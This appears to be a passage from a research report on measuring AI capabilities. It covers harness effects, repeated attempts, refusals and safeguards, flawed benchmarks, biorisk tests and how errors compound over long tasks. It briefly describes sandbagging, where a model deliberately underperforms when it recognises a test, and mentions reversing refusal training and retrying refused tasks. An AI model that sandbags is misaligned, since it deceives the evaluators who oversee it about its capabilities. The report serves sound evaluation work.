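In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared five models in three harnesses on general tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. That gap excludes runs interrupted by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different web tools, so the gap doesn't come only from how each harness organises the work. Among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from the more structured harnesses on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's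 prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5's scores, however, varied by only 4 to 6 points.

Other researchers found that the choice of harness had small effects on scores. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company built for its own models. Neither specialised harness was significantly better. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled comparisons for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. A harness that uses many tokens may therefore lower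 scores only slightly in a test with a generous token budget, but a lot in one with a tight cap.

These results don't support a standard correction for the harness's effect on scores. Using the same harness for every model removes an obvious source of unfairness, but Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the same harness can help one model and hinder another. Testers who tailor the harness to each model can end up tuning it to the benchmark.

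### Number of attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Allowing ten attempts at each task raises success rates of 10% and 20% to 65% and 89%, so a 10-point gap becomes a 24-point one. It raises rates of 60% and 70% to almost exactly 100%, so the gap virtually disappears. Two companies can therefore publish very different gaps for the same pair of models because they count attempts differently. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

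Models can also submit several answers within one run. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, this raised scores by between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Whether a test should provide this feedback depends on the threat. An intruder can see immediately whether an attack on a computer has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may not know for days whether a step has succeeded.

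Allowing several attempts can also favour older models. Splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts, and counting a question as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. The newest models generally gained least. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one long attempt.

### Refusals and further training

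Most benchmarks count a refusal as a failure. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share p of the rest, its score is (1 − r) × p. A model that can solve 70% of hacking challenges but refuses 10% of them scores 63%, below a weaker model that solves 66% and refuses none.

Anthropic has published a direct measurement of this effect. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). The safeguards caused that loss on tasks unrelated to hacking. Fable and Mythos have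 identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so their underlying capability is the same.

A safeguard can also send some of a benchmark's questions to another model, so that the score partly reflects that model's answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how, at Fable 5's launch, the company sent queries on some sensitive topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a benchmark full of hacking tasks would presumably trigger it much more often. The resulting score may fairly reflect what the public can get from the product, but it is a poor measure of what Fable 5 could do if someone removed or evaded the safeguards.

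Users who can retrain a model can also teach it to use particular tools or remove its tendency to refuse. Davidson and colleagues estimated that such training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. Further training can adapt a model to a harness too. METR tested the general GPT-5 in the Codex harness and thinks that GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for coding, might do much better there, though it probably wouldn't complete tasks more than twice as long.

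### Whose elicitation matters

A novice with an ordinary subscription gets the standard harness, a modest budget and all the safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues treat results at low budgets as evidence about misuse by people with few resources, and results at high budgets as evidence about what well-resourced groups could do. A company that worries about both needs results at low and high budgets, and the more dangerous model may differ between the two.

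A group doesn't need much money to reach the high end. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's cyber ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred runs with Opus would cost about $8,500. Skill at building a harness may be scarcer, but one person can build a good harness and share it with everyone else.

Users can also get more out of a model over time, because prices per token fall and developers keep improving harnesses for models already on sale. In one case that Zhang and colleagues cite, an automated search for a better harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% with no change to the model. If this happens, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Decisions about releasing downloadable models should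 therefore depend on what users might get out of them a year or more later, which a launch-day score is likely to understate.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, unless it cheated or had seen the solution in training. If a model fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused the task, used a tool badly or given up too early.

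A model with a low score may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with real users, and it could have a reason to hide what it can do if low scores lead to fewer restrictions. Testers can't rule this out by repeating the test, because the model might hold back every time. Misreading the situation can lower a score too. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes ended an automated test by offering further help to a user who didn't exist.

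Passing a test for a dangerous skill can be much stronger evidence than failing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester gives a model a 50% chance of having the skill. A model with the skill would pass the test 70% of the time, because weak elicitation or sandbagging would hide the skill the other 30%, and a model without it would pass 1% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model has the skill is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.01), or about 99%. After a failure, it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99), or about 23%, which is far too high to call the model safe.

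### How evaluators allow for weak elicitation

A safety margin sets a test's warning level below the score that would cause concern. Suppose a company would be worried by a score of 50% and expects some attackers to spend 16 times its own test budget. That is four doublings, which at 5.4 points each would add about 22 points, so the company should act at 28%. It should also measure the gain per doubling again for each new model, since newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens and last year's margin may be too small.

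Evaluators deal with refusals by testing versions that refuse less. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, for the risk assessments its safety policy requires. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off and warned that the results don't reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. If a company can't supply such a version, testers can repeat the refused tasks. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals with a few repeat attempts.

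Testers can also repeat a test with more resources to see whether the result holds. When Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code didn't seem to have levelled off, METR quadrupled the token budget to 32 million, and its estimate barely changed. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in at least two harnesses to see whether the ranking depends on the harness.

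Comparing models fairly and finding their limits can require different tests. AISI estimates task length using a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the estimates. Capped tests are useful for tracking progress, but safety decisions also require tests with higher token limits.

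### What companies disclose

Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued in 2025 that outsiders mostly couldn't see how companies had elicited their models' capabilities, and that where they could, the effort often looked poor. Anthropic had reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

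In another of Stein-Perlman's examples, researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still doesn't think the model was dangerous, but argues that Meta's low scores could not have ruled the danger out. The examples are hand-picked, as Stein-Perlman admits, so they can't show how large the typical error is.

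Disclosure has improved since then, though unevenly. In March 2026 AISI found that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, turns and time, but not consistently. A few months later it wrote that leading developers were adopting more robust evaluation and reporting practices. According to paddo, users complained in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 had got worse, and it took an outside tester to show that the weights were unchanged and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side in its own results table and, in a footnote, attributed the 5.1-point gap to the safeguards.

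## What an averaged score leaves out

Even a precise score from a well-run test is an average over many questions, so it depends on how many of each kind the test's builders wrote. But someone trying to cause harm may need one kind of skill far more than the others.

### Equal totals, different strengths

Suppose a virology benchmark has 200 questions of three types, and two invented models each answer 140 of them correctly.

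| Type of question | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | 100 | 90 (90%) | 75 (75%) |
| Reading laboratory protocols | 60 | 42 (70%) | 39 (65%) |
| Working out why an experiment failed | 40 | 8 (20%) | 26 (65%) |
| All questions | 200 | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |

Anyone can look up a textbook fact. If novices mostly give up because their experiments fail and they don't know why, model B is much more dangerous than model A, even though their scores are equal. If model A learned six more facts, it would lead by three points but still help these novices less.

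An ordinary average weights each type of question by its share of the test, here 50%, 30% and 20%. If the three types counted equally, model A would score 60% and model B 68%. Neither set of weights reflects how much each skill contributes to harm, and the test's builders may not know how much each does. Developers can publish a separate score for each type, but these are less precise. Model B's 65% on 40 questions has a 95% interval of about ±15 points, which is narrow enough to establish a 45-point difference but not a five-point one.

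*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks that correspond to steps on a possible pathway to harm. Two of the tasks rely on well-documented methods, and some models got perfect scores on one or the other. The third has no published method, and the models did worst on it. A model that always solved the first two and never solved the third would average 67%, but the third is probably where a model could add most to what people can already look up. Several leading models refused the third task on every attempt, so their ability to do it is unknown.

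A model's overall rank can also differ from its rank on risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) studied risk to users, not misuse. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each a combination of model, system prompt and reasoning setting. Each configuration talked with simulated patients in 200 cases, most of which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The overall score covers seven aspects of the conversation, while the risk score covers only two, clinical judgement and how well the model explores the danger a person is in. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, but Claude Fable 5 had the best risk score. One configuration of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked 91st overall and 41st on risk.

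Most configurations did well on nearly every aspect except exploring danger, so averaging in the other aspects narrowed the gaps between their overall scores. Overall scores ranged from 81.2 to 99.0, while risk scores ranged from 52.4 to 96.1. The leading configurations were only 0.01 points apart overall, a meaningless difference given that the AI grader disagreed with the clinicians' consensus on about 6% of the items both had rated. The overall and risk rankings still had a correlation of 0.81, so the overall score is a fair first guide to the risk score, but a bad way to choose between two models near the top.

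### What a point is worth

An improvement of two points can reflect a larger gain in ability near the top of the scale than in the middle. Statisticians often compare such changes on the log-odds scale:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a score are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers and ln is the natural logarithm. At 50% the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 52% the log-odds are 0.08. At 96% the odds are 24 to 1 and at 98% they are 49 to 1, so the log-odds rise from 3.18 to 3.89. This increase of 0.71 is about nine times as large as the increase from 50% to 52%.

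The scale is useful because of a simple model from item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

If this holds, and all the questions on a test are equally hard, the difference in log-odds between two AI models equals the difference in their ability. It would be the same on a harder test. One can therefore work out how large a two-point gap would look on questions that the weaker model answers correctly half the time:

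| Scores on the original test | Difference in log-odds | Scores on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 0.08 | 50% and 52% |
| 80% and 82% | 0.13 | 50% and 53% |
| 90% and 92% | 0.25 | 50% and 56% |
| 96% and 98% | 0.71 | 50% and 67% |

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions and test more than one ability, so the last column is only a rough guide. Log-odds also measure ability rather than harm. If an attack took one step like those on the test, either rise would add the same two points to its chance of success. The rise from 96% to 98% matters more if the real task is harder than the test or has many steps that must all succeed.

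### Saturation, wrong answers and leaked questions

On a 500-question benchmark, a model that scores 96% fails 20 questions and one that scores 98% fails 10. A few bad questions can account for that difference. Suppose ten of the answer keys are wrong, and both models make ten genuine mistakes on the other 490 questions. Model A answers the ten bad questions correctly but gets no credit. Model B was trained on the answer keys and repeats their errors. Model A scores 96% and model B scores 98%, although they are equally good.

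A benchmark can therefore become saturated, and stop separating the leading models, before they reach 100%. On the test above, a model that was always right would score only 98%. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, treated a benchmark as saturated if the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the scale, which ruled out four of their 56 benchmarks. This standard is lenient for comparing two leading models, since a benchmark can separate the best model from the median but not from the second best. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), 12 of 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

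Cybersecurity benchmarks can saturate quickly. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells security testing, so it has an interest in making this claim, but AISI had the same problem with its isolated hacking challenges.

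When models score near the top of a benchmark, many of their remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark itself. Researchers cleaned up older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) and found that wrong labels and bad questions had caused most of the apparent errors on the majority of them. The share ranged from none to 93%, so a reader can't apply one figure to every benchmark.

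Bad grading can distort large gaps too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six benchmarks. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 26.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%. The main problem was an automatic grader that rejected correct formulas if they looked different from the answer key. After corrections, all three models scored between 87% and 91%, and GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last place to first.

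Corrections can also widen a gap. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 15 points to 33 after correction, perhaps because faulty grading had marked more of the better model's correct answers wrong. The corrections to PHYBench and three of the other benchmarks help GPT-5.6-Sol most, because the physicists examined only questions it had failed on every attempt and removed the bad ones.

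OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them. The experts found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), such as hidden tests that required a function name that wasn't in the task description. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

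GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. All three models that OpenAI probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Leaked test material could have produced that gain, though this doesn't prove it did. If two models were trained on different amounts of the test, the gap between their scores partly reflects that difference.

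Testers can find out whether bad questions explain a small gap between two models by checking only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't affect the gap. They need to check both models' failures by the same standard, or the corrections will favour one of them.

### Whether the questions match the obstacles to harm

A benchmark with perfect answer keys may still test the wrong thing. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. The three most common public benchmarks differ in how closely they resemble the work of making a biological weapon.

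The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz and note that the benchmark was meant to help researchers make models forget such knowledge. Some of the questions are easy to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they removed every question that three models could answer from the options alone, 868 of the 1,273 remained. A lead of a few points on WMDP may therefore come from better guessing.

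In ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench benchmark, a model has to find an error that the benchmark's builders inserted into a published laboratory protocol. These errors may not resemble the ones people make in practice, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, comes closest to real work. Its questions cover troubleshooting virology experiments, often with images, and the builders tried to avoid anything a person could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 had reached 43.8% by the time of the Epoch AI review.

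Anthropic called the VCT saturated in its Claude 4 report because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought that judgment was probably a mistake. Scores have risen since then. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% ± 0.3 points for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, the highest score SecureBio has recorded so far and higher than that of any expert who took the test. The 0.3-point margin can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same 322 questions, because a new set of questions could easily move the score by two or three points.

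All three benchmarks leave out obstacles that sceptics consider decisive. Making a biological weapon takes manual skills learned through practice, a well-equipped laboratory that doesn't attract attention, and repeated physical testing. If these obstacles are what stop most people, a gap of a few points on any of the benchmarks makes little difference to the risk. Ho and Berg think the objections are valid but overstated. Virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have laboratory access. Only laboratory trials can test how much such obstacles matter.

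Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on these benchmarks is reassuring and a high one is ambiguous. A pass is better evidence than a failure about whether a model has the tested skill, but having that skill doesn't show that the model can help someone through all the other obstacles. A failure rules out one kind of help if the elicitation was good. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still judged Anthropic largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

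### Specialised tests and general ability

A specialised test may largely repeat what general benchmarks have already shown. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the scores of 46 models on 14 general benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and reading. Separately for base models and chat models, they calculated the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This average, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 72% of the variation in one group and 71% in the other. They then compared it with results on safety benchmarks.

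Models with higher capabilities scores also knew more about weapons. The correlations between those scores and the three parts of WMDP were between 0.86 and 0.91 in size (they are negative in the study because it counted knowledge of weapons as unsafe). Among chat models, capabilities scores had a correlation of 0.80 with a well-known set of ethics tests, so a company could present a generally better model as a more ethical one, which is the "safetywashing" of the paper's title. But the correlation was close to zero for several tests of whether a chat model resists harmful requests.

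Newer studies support part of this finding. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models and found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal measured something distinct. Sharing an answer format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than sharing a subject.

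Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation between AI agents' safety scores and general knowledge depended on the scoring rule. In one benchmark, models have to recognise unsafe actions in records of an agent's work. A score that counted both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but the share of safe records that models correctly identified as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The researchers also found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it vanished when they tested 18.

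A high correlation across many models is little help in comparing two models that are close together. Suppose scores on a virology test have a standard deviation of 15 points across all models and a correlation of 0.87 with general ability. General ability explains 0.87², or 76%, of the variance. Among models with the same general ability, the standard deviation is still 15 × √0.24, or about 7 points. Two models with identical general scores could easily differ on the virology test by more than the gaps companies usually report, so general benchmarks can't replace it.

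A gap on the specialised test can still matter for risk when general ability explains it, because a model that has become better at everything, including virology, can give more help with virology. Ren and colleagues recommend continuing to track dangerous capabilities that grow with general ability. Comparing specialised scores with general ones is more useful for finding exceptions. If a model's general scores predict a five-point lead in virology and it leads by fifteen, testers should find out why, for instance by checking for leaked questions or specialised training data.

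Developers can also create such exceptions deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues trained small models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. Both groups of models did about equally well on general benchmarks. But the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on a version of WMDP's biology questions that prevented them from comparing the answer options.

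## From single steps to whole tasks

Most benchmark items are single questions or short exercises. A laboratory project or an attack on a company's network takes many steps, and one failed step can waste all the work before it. A small gap between models on single steps can therefore grow or vanish over the whole task.

### How small advantages compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and one failure ends the attempt. The probability P of completing the task is then p multiplied by itself n times:

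P = pⁿ

The table applies this formula to two pairs of models. In each pair, one model is two points better than the other on every step.

| Steps in the task | 60% per step | 62% per step | 97% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 9.2% | 85.9% | 95.1% |
| 32 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 37.7% | 72.5% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4.8% | 36.6% |
| 500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.7% |

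On a task of 32 steps, the length of AISI's "The Last Ones", the lead of two points per step grows to about 35 points for the stronger pair, whose chances of success are 72.5% and 37.7%. The weaker pair's chances are about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 13 million. The better model in the weaker pair is nearly three times as likely to succeed as the other, a larger ratio than the stronger pair's, but an attacker would almost certainly fail with either.

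The two pairs differ so much because a rise from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of a model's errors, while a rise from 60% to 62% removes only a twentieth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the number of steps H at which a model's chance of finishing falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p

With the success rate s set at 50%, a model can complete about 23 steps at 97% accuracy and 69 at 99%, but fewer than two at 60% or 62%. Near the top of the scale, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.5% therefore increases task length by the same factor as going from 98% to 99%, so benchmark gains can shrink from year to year while task length keeps growing at the same pace.

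The effect of the gap also depends on how long the harmful task is. The 99% model's lead over the 97% model is widest on tasks of about 54 steps, which they complete 58% and 19% of the time, respectively. Both models usually complete five-step tasks and nearly always fail at 500-step tasks.

Compounding magnifies sampling error too. If a model answers 97% of 500 questions correctly, the Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 95.1% to 98.2%. Over 32 steps, those limits correspond to completion rates of 20% and 55%.

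### Uneven and related steps

The steps in a real task are not equally hard. If a model always succeeds at 31 of 32 steps but succeeds at the other only 4% of the time, its average is still 97%, but it finishes the task 4% of the time instead of the 38% expected if it had a 97% chance at every step. If the steps are independent, a bottleneck always lowers the completion rate for a given average, because that rate is highest when all the steps are equally hard for the model.

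Steps can also succeed or fail together, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the 97% model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all networks and 94.1% on the other half. It then finishes 56% of attacks. If the 99% model gets 99.9% of steps right on the easier half and 98.1% on the harder half, it finishes 75%, and its lead is little more than half what the simple formula predicts.

If we assume nothing about how the steps are related, an average of 97% per step could mean a completion rate anywhere from 4% to 97%, and an average of 99% could mean anywhere from 68% to 99%. Because these ranges overlap, the model with the lower average may finish more often.

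Accuracy can also fall during a long task. If a model's accuracy per step starts at 99% and declines evenly to 95% by the end of a 32-step task, it completes the task 38% of the time. Someone who tested only the first few steps would expect 72%.

### Repairing mistakes

The formula treats every error as fatal, but models can notice errors and correct them. If a model repairs a share c of its errors, each step eventually succeeds with probability

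p + (1 − p) × c

If both models in the stronger pair repair half their errors, they complete all 32 steps 62% and 85% of the time, so the gap narrows. Repair can also make a model useful when it would otherwise almost never finish the task. If the models that get 60% and 62% of steps right repaired nine tenths of their errors, they would finish 27% and 29% of the time.

A model that is better at fixing its errors can finish more tasks than one that makes fewer errors. A model that gets 97% of steps right and fixes 80% of its errors finishes 82% of the time, while one that gets 99% right and fixes only 20% finishes 77% of the time. A benchmark that grades one answer per question would rank the second model higher. How many errors can be fixed depends on the task. A hacker can usually rerun a program that crashed, but nobody can recover a ruined laboratory sample or cancel an alarm that a security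 team has already seen.

### Repeated attempts

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ, applies to whole tasks as well as to single questions. Five attempts raise the stronger pair's completion rates from 38% and 72% to 91% and 99.8%. If attempts are unlimited, the 99% model's advantage is that it needs fewer attempts per success, 1.4 on average compared with 2.7 for the 97% model.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success per attempt, six attempts would solve 98% of them. Given GPT-5's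 actual results, six attempts would solve about two thirds at most.

A failed attempt may also alert the victim. If each failure has a probability a of shutting the attacker out for good, the chance of eventual success is

P / (P + a × (1 − P))

When *a* is 50%, the stronger pair succeed 55% and 84% of the time. Unlimited retries are realistic for someone who attacks thousands of small companies and doesn't care which ones they breach, but much less so for someone who needs to get into a particular well-guarded network.

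### How long real models keep going

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until the 69th turn.

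Part of the decline came from the growing length of the record that the models had to read. To look for another cause, the researchers edited the record to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, and larger models were just as prone to this. Because errors lead to more errors, correcting them early is more valuable. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

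The researchers then gave leading models of 2025 many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5 would have got about 99.99% of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%. A difference of 0.04 points per step, too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect, would account for a fivefold difference in length.

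The experiment isolates one weakness, using sums that a few lines of code could do without error. Sinha and colleagues think models must improve on this weakness to complete long real tasks, but that this won't be enough, because real tasks involve many possible actions and often have more than one correct plan.

### METR's time horizons

Like AISI, METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its testers run a model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on this curve is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long the model works.

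*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR later put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

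METR revised its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. For hacking tasks, AISI estimated in February that the length of task models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since outpaced earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

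The error bars on single models are very wide. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those were guesses, and that the model solved nearly everything else. If success falls with task length as in the compounding formula, a model with a 5.3-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour task 7% of the time, and one with a 66-hour horizon would complete it 81% of the time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

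The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in the human times affect all models, so they partly cancel when one model's horizon is divided by another's.

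Errors in measured time horizons don't cancel completely when two models are compared. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%. Opus 4.5's horizon relative to GPT-5's therefore fell by more than a quarter, although neither model had changed. In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything between no reduction and 60%.

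Doubling a model's horizon also takes a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

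METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. AI agents do worse on messier work, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon can't necessarily replace twelve hours of work by someone who knows a particular company. The success rate an attacker needs may also not be 50%. An attacker who can easily retry can use a model that succeeds one time in twenty, but one who has a single chance needs a model that almost never fails.

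### Sudden jumps

Compounding can make steady progress look sudden. If successive models get 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of steps right, they complete a 32-step task 0.1%, 3%, 19% and 72% of the time. Someone who sees only the completion rates would think the first two models couldn't do the task and the last one had suddenly learned how.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, which small language models lacked and large ones seemed to acquire suddenly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Graders had given credit only when every digit of an answer was right, so scores followed the same pⁿ pattern. When the researchers instead measured how much of each answer was wrong, the same models improved smoothly with size.

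Their argument is useful for forecasting, because testers who record how far each attempt gets can see a model approaching success before it completes any task. For estimating harm, though, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. If an intruder fails at the last step before reaching a power station's control system, the power stays on, even if 97% of the attack was correct. A partial score is more accurate for crimes that do damage along the way, as when an intruder copies customers' records before getting stuck.

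Some jumps are real changes in ability, as when a model learns a necessary step that earlier models always failed. A record of each attempt helps tell the two cases apart. If successive models get steadily further through the task, small improvements are probably adding up. If they all stop at the same place until one gets past it, that model has probably gained a missing skill.

### Irregular's tests of Sol and Astra

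The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on both short and long hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short challenges: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
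| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

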